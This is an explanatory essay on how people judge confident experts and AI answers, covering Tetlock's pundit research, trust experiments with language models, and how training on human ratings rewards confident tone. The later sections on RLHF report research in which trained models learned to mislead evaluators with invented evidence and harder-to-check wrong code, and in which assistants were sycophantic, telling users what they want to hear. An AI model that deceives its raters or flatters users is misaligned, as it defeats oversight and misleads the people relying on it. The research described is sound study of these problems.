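Until recently nobody had tracked how often pundits were right, the psychologist Philip Tetlock writes in The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*. This may help explain why editors keep calling pundits who are often wrong. Tetlock tracked experts' forecasts for about 20 years and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He studied 284 experts (Reason, *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*) and collected 82,361 forecasts (Journal of Accountancy). Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government gaining strength, losing it or staying as it was, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. The experts rated how likely each outcome was on a scale from 0 to 10.

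The experts Tetlock studied did only slightly better on average than random guessing, and the famous ones did worse than the unknown ones, according to Marquette University Law School. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand "were more overconfident than their colleagues". The famous experts may therefore have known as much as the others but overstated what they knew.

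For example, an expert might pick the right one of three outcomes half the time, when guessing would be right a third of the time. We can score him by squared distance, as with the two stock advisers, and add up the scores for the three outcomes (lower is better). If he gives his favorite an 80% chance and the others 10% each, he scores 0.06 when he is right and 1.46 when he is wrong, for an average of 0.76. Someone who knows nothing and gives each outcome a one-third chance scores 0.67. If the same expert gave his favorite only 50% and the others 25% each, he would average 0.63 and beat the person who knows nothing.

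Fame might encourage experts to exaggerate, or the media might pick those who already do. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that an expert who wants media attention should be strident rather than diffident. Audiences may also overrate bold forecasters by remembering only their correct predictions. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says that "hedgehogs", his name for experts who see the world through one big idea, made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions of the last 50 years, although they did worse on average.

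Producers decide who appears on television, so Tetlock's results can't show what viewers want. In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) studied Twitter, where people choose whom to follow. They collected over a billion tweets around the 2012 baseball playoffs and used software to find 1.6 million predictions. They counted a prediction as confident if it used a strong verb, such as "destroy" instead of "beat". The table shows how many more followers accounts with each quality had, after controlling for factors such as the account's age and how often its owner tweeted.

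| Pundits | Getting every game right | Always sounding confident |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.5% | almost 17% |
| Amateurs | 7% | almost 20% |

Smith and Wooten conclude that the public, not just the networks, wants confident pundits. The amateurs' results support this, since no producer selected them. But the comparison between confidence and accuracy is biased against finding an effect of accuracy. Followers could have noticed a pundit's habitual choice of verbs for years, whereas most had probably started following him before the playoff games that determined his accuracy.

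A few games are also a poor test of skill. If a pundit makes ten predictions, luck alone typically moves his success rate by about 16 percentage points. If pundits' true accuracy varies by only 5 points, about 9% of the variation in their records reflects skill. The estimated effect of accuracy would then be less than a tenth of the true effect, and correcting for this would raise the 3.5% estimate for professionals to nearly 40%.

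The accuracy scores may be unreliable. Smith and Wooten list six verified accounts, including ESPN's, that together got only about 41 of 131 predictions right, when tossing a coin should get about half right. The predictions were about the same few games, so one upset could make many of them wrong, but the software may also have misread some tweets.

The measure of confidence is also ambiguous. "The Bears will destroy the Dogs" expresses certainty, but it also predicts a lopsided game. Such predictions are more fun to read than cautious ones, especially for a Bears fan, so some people may follow a pundit for entertainment and not because they mistake confidence for expertise.

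### Comparing the records with the experiments

The records match the experiments most closely in showing that people make little use of track records they have to look up. Most participants in the weight-guessing task never paid to check a confident adviser. Report cards and BrokerCheck are free, but a person has to know they exist, find them and understand them. The pundit studies also fit the finding that confidence has more influence when errors are hard to notice, though neither study varied how easily an audience could check a forecast.

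These records don't show whether people misjudge experts or want something other than accuracy from them. Experimenters can address this by paying participants for right answers. The closest real-life equivalent would be gamblers who buy betting tips, since they lose money if they choose a tipster for his style. Records of people's conversations with AI systems are ambiguous in the same way, because a user may prefer an answer for being pleasant.

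Records can also make a cue look less valid than it is, because they usually include only experts who have already met some standard. Every surgeon in the state reports was licensed to operate, so having a license can't correlate with death rates among them. A license is still an excellent guide for a patient choosing between a surgeon and an unlicensed healer. Star ratings may likewise identify the few dangerous doctors better than they rank the many competent ones. Okike and colleagues had only 13 surgeons with fewer than three stars, too few to test this.

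## Experiments on how people judge AI answers

The knee patient can also ask a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers in natural language. Its reply may well be clearer than her surgeon's. A surgeon's clear answer to an unexpected question is some evidence of expertise, but a language model can write an equally clear answer whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose a surgeon is right 70% of the time, and speaks fluently in 80% of his right answers and 40% of his wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 56 are fluent and right and 12 are fluent and wrong, so a fluent answer has an 82% chance of being right. Of the 32 hesitant answers, only 14 (44%) are right. If a model is also right 70% of the time but always fluent, its fluency can't help a patient tell which answers are wrong. If she judges the model as she has learned to judge surgeons, she will think each answer has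 an 82% chance of being right, when the actual chance is 70%.

The studies of human experts therefore predict that users will struggle to tell a model's good answers from its bad ones and will tend to trust it too much. People who know the subject, or who find out which answers were right, should do better. The models named in the experiments range from GPT-3 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so all are older than the best current models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't help users find the ones that remain.

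### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 122 Americans to each judge 40 answers from a model. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants read each question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

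The researchers also extracted the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (guessing would give 50%).

| Model | Using the model's own probability | Using people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

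People did only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about accuracy, but most of it didn't reach the people who read the explanations.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This is partly because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only 55% and 50% of them right. Someone who expected the models to do as well as usual would therefore have overestimated their accuracy. The selection doesn't explain why participants could hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

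In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations varied in length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right.

After judging each of the model's multiple-choice answers, participants chose their own. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%.

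### Medical answers

Patients often can't check medical advice themselves, and a wrong answer may harm them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from a telemedicine website and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers as high for 56% of them and low for the rest.

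In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In another, 96 people rated answers without knowing the source.

| Answer | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Share who called it valid | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 4.26 | 95% | 4.58 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 4.06 | 87% | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 81% | 3.97 |

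On trustworthiness and validity, only the high-accuracy AI answers differed significantly from the doctors' answers. On ease of understanding, both kinds did.

The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence of excessive trust than the paper's title suggests. The doctors had typed quick replies, some with spelling mistakes, and readers found these harder to follow than the AI's answers. Six other physicians, who rated the answers without knowing who had written them, found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors'. Readers' trustworthiness ratings for the high- and low-accuracy AI answers differed by only 0.2 points. This is more worrying, because it suggests that readers noticed little of the difference in accuracy seen by the four physicians who had labelled those answers. But "low accuracy" did not always mean wrong, since it included answers that most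 of the four had marked as "maybe" accurate.

Orson Xu and colleagues compared laypeople with physicians in a skin diagnosis experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 and described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. When the AI was right, these explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13%, more than anything else the researchers tested. When the AI was wrong, the explanations reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, also the largest drop in the study.

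Xu, whom Columbia quotes, does not say whether these are percentage points. If laypeople were right half the time to begin with, a gain of 13 points would bring them to 63%, but a relative gain of 13% would bring them only to about 57%. Either way, if both changes start from the same accuracy, an AI has to be right often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses:

21 / (13 + 21) ≈ 0.62

If the tool is right less than 62% of the time, its explanations leave laypeople worse off on average. Even if it is right 90% of the time, the 10% of patients who get wrong answers are worse off, and they don't know their answers are wrong.

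Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave them bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu argues that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas other people may be persuaded partly by the explanation itself. This agrees with Petty and Cacioppo's view that people need ability as well as motivation to weigh an argument.

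Physicians did better when they formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion. Those who saw the suggestion first deferred to it more, especially if it came with an explanation. A patient with a knee problem could likewise write down what she has noticed before asking a model, although she has much less medical knowledge to help her recognize a wrong answer.

### What happens when a model says it is unsure

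A model's answers could express its internal probability in words for people who can't see it. Steyvers and colleagues tested three versions of the answers, with the model's confidence worded as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Participants were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident, whichever model had produced it.

In this experiment, the wording didn't depend on the model's real confidence. To estimate the effect of matching them, the researchers reanalyzed only the cases in which the two happened to match, such as an "I am not sure" on a question where the model's internal probability was low. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, since no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did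 might learn to rely on the wording more.

Participants' own answers did not improve, even in the matching cases. Suppose a model gives the most likely of four options a 40% chance, and the user knows nothing about the subject. The other three options share the remaining 60%, or 20% each, so her best choice is still the model's answer. Learning that this answer is probably wrong helps her only if she can consult another source, as the knee patient could by asking a surgeon. Participants had no other source.

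Real models do not yet choose such phrases very well. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) told three models to answer exam questions in five languages and say how certain they were. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 15% of the time. Two versions of Llama 3.1 were wrong in 39% and 49% of such answers. They were about as accurate when they hedged as when they sounded certain, so their wording was almost useless for judging whether an answer was right.

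Rathi and colleagues also recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions and the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's…", in both English and their other language. They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The last column of the table is the product of the first two figures, which estimates how often someone would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong.

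| Language | Relied on strong wording | GPT-4o wrong when its wording was strong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The product is only a rough guide because the error rate comes from exam questions and the reliance rate from geography questions. Participants also never saw an actual answer, which they might have found implausible. It is debatable whether relying on strong wording two-thirds of the time is too much, because GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were right 85% of the time, far more often than most people would be if they guessed capitals.

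A hedge that works in one language may fail in another. Japanese speakers often say "I think" or "maybe" even when they are fairly sure, and GPT-4o used such phrases in 59% of its Japanese answers. The same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. They were probably right to give less weight to such common phrases, but this means adding more hedges won't necessarily make Japanese users more careful.

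Rathi and colleagues also note that models seldom indicate their confidence unless asked, and that earlier research found people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones. A patient who reads "The cartilage will not heal by itself" may take it as certain, although the answer includes no claim of certainty.

### Learning that a model is wrong

Someone who uses the same model every day might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how sure they were. The questions were tricky, and people in a pilot got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

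The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one, included in some experiments, was right twice. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to the adviser's answer.

In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to be as persuasive as possible and was allowed to make things up. Experiment 1 had 123 students, who learned the correct answer after each conversation, and Experiment 2 had 128 students, who did not. In both, the last conversation was about a question the student had felt unsure of, and the model gave the right answer to about half of the students.

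Experiment 3, with 420 students, was a harder test. The last conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating the model's answer. The table shows how many students ended up choosing the model's answer to the last question.

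| Experiment | Feedback on earlier answers | Helpful model | Unhelpful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (student unsure) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (student unsure) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (student sure and right) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (student sure and right) | No | 38% | 48% |
| 3, hint only | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| 3, hint only | No | 19% | 16% |

When students got feedback, they followed a model that had been right much more than they followed one that had been wrong, but the model's record made no detectable difference when they got no feedback. In Experiment 3, the unhelpful model led by 10 points, which is only about one standard error, so the result doesn't show that people prefer bad advice. Sah and colleagues found a similar pattern with human advisers, whose accuracy affected how much people relied on them only when people could see the results.

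It would be easy to read the 67% as a success, but every one of those students gave up a right answer. Still, they may have reasoned well. The model had just been right four times out of four, and by design the feedback had shown each student that two of her own four confident answers were wrong. Suppose she began by thinking that the adviser was equally likely to be an expert who is right 95% of the time or someone who guesses. After four right answers, the odds are 13 to 1 that it is an expert, and its next answer has a 92% chance of being right. Across all four experiments, people's own answers were right only 55% of the time when they were at least 90% sure. If the two sources are independent and disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is

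(0.92 × 0.45) / (0.92 × 0.45 + 0.08 × 0.55) ≈ 0.90

She was misled because the researchers made a reliable adviser wrong at the moment that counted.

The students' behavior in Experiment 1 is harder to defend. They had seen the model get four questions wrong in a row and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still followed it on the last question. They knew little about that question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The rest presumably found the argument convincing whatever they thought of the model. In Experiment 3, conversations changed more than twice as many minds as bare hints (42% against 17%), so the arguments clearly mattered.

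### Why a bad record went unnoticed

Pescetelli and Yeung's participants could identify accurate advisers without feedback by checking the advice against answers they felt sure of. Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues could not do this, because each discussed two confident answers that were right and two that were wrong. The helpful model agreed with the right answers and the unhelpful model agreed with the wrong ones, so both models agreed with each student twice and disagreed twice. Outside the experiments, a person who asks a model about her own job will mostly be right when she is sure, so she should find the model's errors more easily.

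The students resisted false claims to some extent. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, among students without feedback who disagreed with the model, it changed the minds of 81% when it argued for a right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. But students who had resisted the unhelpful model's claims, without being told they were right to, were no more suspicious of it in the fifth conversation. In Sperber's terms, they were vigilant about the claims but not about the source.

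Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true claims had an advantage over false ones of about one percentage point when people were 50% sure of their own answer, and 17 points when they were 90% sure. People are most likely to ask a model about things they are unsure of, where true claims seem to have the smallest advantage.

Even students who noticed the errors couldn't tell what had caused them. In Experiment 1, they thought the unhelpful model was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have followed instructions to mislead them.

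Several features of these experiments limit what they show about everyday use. Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to defend a wrong answer, although they may do it by accident. The experiments used questions that people often get wrong, and the researchers chose which ones each person would discuss based on that person's confidence. Experiment 3 had only 39 to 61 students in each group. Nobody was rewarded for accuracy. Each person had only five short conversations in a single session, so daily users might learn more, or grow more attached to a model, over months.

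### AI advisers, human advisers and labels

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using American adults instead of students. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, and all received feedback. Across all conversations, they ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. In first conversations where participant and adviser disagreed, before the adviser had a track record, the figures were 83% and 50%.

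These human advisers were other participants, not experts, and they had to defend a randomly assigned answer, often one they didn't believe. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when their assigned answer was right, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, such as that Mount Everest isn't a mile tall. We can't tell from this comparison whether the knee patient would believe GPT-5 over a surgeon.

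The human advisers' clumsiness may have helped listeners. In the last conversation, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood, a gap of 32 percentage points. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a gap of 15 points. We would expect this pattern if human arguments sound worse when they are wrong and a model's arguments sound good either way, but the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

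People nevertheless seem to trust text less when it is labeled as AI-written. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, how logical 32 comments on news stories were. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that something must be right because people have always done it. Everyone rated comments from the same pool under different labels. The table shows the average ratings of the fallacious comments.

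| Label | Rated logic of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by an AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by an AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The AI label did no harm compared with no label. The human label made people more lenient about bad reasoning and more trusting of the commenter. People rated sound comments similarly under every label. Those who thought a human was the main author finished about three minutes sooner on average, perhaps because they read less critically.

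These results are compatible with Experiment 4, because Nahar and colleagues changed the label and kept the text the same, while Jones and colleagues compared different texts without labels. A model can lose a little because people know it is an AI and still gain much more by arguing better. Afterwards, 94% of the participants who talked to GPT-5 said their adviser was an AI, but it had still persuaded most of them.

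Shekar and colleagues found that readers who saw no labels trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more than the doctors'. In the same project, 100 other people saw the answers with randomly assigned labels. They trusted the accurate AI answers more when these were labeled as a doctor's. The labels made no detectable difference to their trust in the low-accuracy answers.

How people judge AI answers probably also depends on the task. Nahar and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people rated news and creative writing lower when an AI was involved, but relied on AI, or even preferred it, for decisions they thought it could handle. Readers may think a person is needed to give an opinion about tradition but not to answer a question about probability.

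### Warnings and evidence displays

Many chatbots carry a short warning that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard warning with more detailed ones in an experiment with 500 people. The detailed warnings described particular risks, either in general or for health questions, and some also explained how language models produce such errors. Everyone then watched the same scripted health conversations with a chatbot.

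The detailed warnings lowered trust in AI health information by 0.45 standard deviations compared with the standard warning. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw a detailed warning would trust the AI less about 62% of the time. Warnings about health lowered trust more than general ones. But the warnings did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI.

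That may be a reasonable response, because learning that a tool sometimes invents facts, and that its inventions look like its other answers, gives people no new way to tell them apart. The warnings did make people more confident if they had done well on a short test of AI knowledge, perhaps because they knew how to use the information. Those who did poorly lost more trust and became no more confident. The warnings didn't change people's preference for AI over a web search for emotional companionship.

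Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the AI too much, and even then it may not help them spot errors. If a warning lowers a patient's trust in every answer by the same amount, she is no better at picking out the wrong ones, just as trusting all surgeons less wouldn't help her choose between two of them. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether people relied on good answers more than bad ones.

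Another approach is to show the evidence for each claim. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that split a model's answers about scientific papers into separate claims, matched each with evidence from the papers, and marked claims that had no support. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit a model's text, and did a similar task with ordinary source citations. They trusted the model less after using the new interface. But Martin-Boyle and colleagues detected no change in how confident participants were in their final text, or in how much of the model's text they edited.

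The study had 26 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Little editing is also the right response if the text is mostly sound. Participants liked seeing the evidence but found the screen cluttered and were short of time. Laypeople would presumably find it even harder to judge whether a passage in a scientific paper supports a claim.

Sources may help people judge AI answers better than explanations do. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong, while sources that people could check reduced their reliance on wrong answers. But sources help only if people check them. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted court decisions that an AI system had invented, although they could have looked them up, and the court punished them.

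### How often people question AI answers

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for signs that users check AI answers in real conversations. They collected 489,283 AI answers, each paired with the user's next message, from people who had shared their conversations publicly or agreed to let researchers use them. The conversations took place between 2023 and 2025, most with ChatGPT and some with Gemini, Grok or Perplexity. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

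Users asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those replies, and carried on in the rest. Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations, so many people may rarely do so.

The answers gave users little to check. They appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority 31.9% of the time, but included a written web address only 1.33% of the time, though the saved records may be missing some links that users saw. Much like an expert's title, a phrase such as "studies show" suggests that there are good grounds for a claim without letting the reader see them.

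When answers expressed uncertainty, users were more likely to ask for support and to dispute them, and the increase was slightly larger for asking. This fits the experiments in which hedged wording made people less confident. But Biswas and Lin could not assign the wording at random, and models may hedge most on questions where users would have challenged the answer anyway.

Another language model sorted the replies. A human reviewer agreed with it on 89% of the replies it labeled as requests for support and 92% of those it labeled as disputes, but did not look for cases it had missed. The records also don't show what people did elsewhere. For example, a patient who reads an answer about her knee, says nothing more and calls her surgeon is counted as having accepted the answer.

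Questioning an answer also differs from checking it. A user who wrongly disputes a correct answer counts as questioning it. One who asks "Are you sure?" gets her reply from the same model, so she has no independent check on the answer.

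## Human ratings used to train AI systems

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a text. To turn it into an assistant, they usually train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. These raters are often laypeople in the subjects the answers cover, so the cues that sway them can shape the answers users later receive.

The best-known method of training AI systems on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), described in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). Raters compare answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second system, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts the raters' choices. Developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before. They need the reward model because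 training requires far more judgments than people could supply.

### From raters' choices to a score

The usual formula makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Under the logistic function, equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

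Suppose raters compare two answers to the knee patient's question about cartilage. Correctness adds 0.8 to an answer's score, a confident tone adds 0.6, and nothing else matters. A hesitant right answer scores 0.8 and a confident wrong one 0.6, so the right answer wins 55% of the time. If the raters can't check the answers, correctness may add only 0.2. The right answer then scores 0.4 lower than the wrong one and wins 40% of the time, so training favors the wrong one.

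Training rewards a confident tone even in the first case. A confident right answer scores 1.4 and beats a hesitant right one 65% of the time, and a confident wrong answer beats a hesitant wrong one just as often. Sounding sure therefore raises the model's score whether or not the answer is right, even though the raters care more about correctness than tone. If the model ends up always sounding sure, people can't use its tone to judge whether an answer is right.

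Training can also turn raters' modest preference into a near certainty. Shapira and colleagues show that ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × difference in scores), where β is how hard the developers push for high scores. If a model starts out giving a hesitant right answer and a confident wrong one equally often, and the wrong one scores 0.4 higher, then with a β of 1 it will give the wrong answer 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. This rises to 88% with a β of 5 and 98% with a β of 10. The risk is smaller for a model that starts out giving the wrong answer 1% of the time, because a β of 5 raises this to only 7%.

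### Assertive answers and missed errors

The example assumes that raters reward confidence and give too little weight to errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found signs of both. They asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors in AI answers and another to rate the answers' overall quality. Factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than a refusal to answer did.

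In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. The correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68.

Good answers may also seem more assertive, so that correlation doesn't show that raters mistook confidence for quality. The instruction for caution also told the models to write as if they didn't know the topic. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin, so a low rating for that answer is fair. Gaertig and Simmons also distinguished advisers who seem ignorant from advice that states its uncertainty.

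The error counts are better evidence. Crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. However, the researchers were checking their own hypothesis and concede that their judgments were not strictly unbiased.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) later found a similar bias in five reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer with the hedge. When the hedge came before the right answer, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Some penalty for hedging a right answer is sensible, since a direct answer is more useful, but hedging a wrong answer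 should raise its score.

A penalty for hedging should produce models that seldom hedge when they are wrong, and *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports this pattern, with no hedge in 75.3% of the models' wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers, so a hedge still gave some indication that an answer was wrong. These figures describe finished models, so they don't show how much of the pattern comes from ratings. Hosking and colleagues had only preliminary evidence on that point, from comparing models that also differed in other ways.

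In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn that users of finished AI systems may mistake polished style for reliability. If raters make the same mistake, training on their ratings can pass it on to people who never saw those ratings.

### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training on such rewards affects a model and the people who check it. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

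After training, the models got more approval from raters, but their work was hardly more often correct. The table shows the increase in approval and how often raters accepted wrong answers. To make the comparison fair, the last two columns include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Increase in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
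|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from a public website | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model was better at defending wrong answers. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed the few tests that raters wrote for them. The raters weren't careless. The readers earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for an incorrect one, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

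Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-4.5 to be persuasive in their experiments, but the models that Wen and colleagues trained had no such instructions. Shapira and colleagues explain how models can become persuasive without them. Training makes any feature more common if it is already overrepresented among high-scoring answers, whatever the developers wanted. If raters accept invented statistics, answers that contain them will score well.

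The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The three-minute time limit also mattered, because the passages ran to several thousand words, far more than anyone can read carefully in that time. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so the raters mainly lacked time rather than expertise.

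Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based directly on whether their work was correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The harm in the main experiment therefore came from the mismatch between the reward and correctness, not from this kind of training itself.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, even when it is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

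To find out whether ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. GPT-4 labeled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a logistic formula like the one above to estimate how much each feature affected which answer people preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. People also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

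No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A lead of 0.24 raises an even chance to 56%, so the 0.6 for a confident tone in the cartilage example is probably too large for typical ratings. But the true weights may be larger than 0.24, because GPT-4's labels contain errors and the statistical method pulls small effects toward zero.

Sharma and colleagues also compared answers to 266 common misconceptions. A reward model used in training Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably on harder topics. They hadn't stated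 the misconceptions themselves, so they had no obvious reason to feel flattered by agreement. Their errors may show how hard it is to reject a well-written falsehood without looking anything up.

It is less clear that training on ratings makes models more sycophantic overall. Some forms of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 went through this training, but two forms decreased when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of several answers from another model. Shapira and colleagues later found a likely reason for these mixed results. They took many questions in which the user had suggested something false, and had reward models score 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on these questions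 and reduced it on the others.

A few good corrections can outweigh a general preference for agreement. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so clear that they choose it over the agreeing answer 99% of the time. In log-odds, each of the nine scores 0.41 below the agreeing answer and the tenth scores 4.6 above it, so the average correction scores about 0.1 higher than agreement. Training would then favor the clear correction, if the model sometimes produces it.

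Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, including versions that had only learned to predict text. Even these shifted toward an answer suggested in the question, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. Models can therefore learn to use credentials as a cue before anyone rates their answers.

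The tendency to change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" had a different origin. The text-prediction models that could be tested this way mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training gave up correct answers more often. In the Tülu 3 family, the tendency was strongest after the first stage of that training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and training on preferences then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at each stage. This is evidence against preference ratings being the only cause, though most of the models were small and all answered multiple-choice questions, so longer conversations with larger models may differ.

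Another objection, from Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, is that researchers call answers sycophantic without testing how people perceive them. If a model apologizes for a right answer, a user might take the apology as politeness, weakness or proof that she was right.

### Correcting votes for style

The public votes in Wen and colleagues' experiment came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank models, and developers also use them for training. Because voters write their own questions, they may favor answers that repeat their mistakes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters will favor sycophantic answers more when the same person writes the question and judges the answers, but they haven't tested this.

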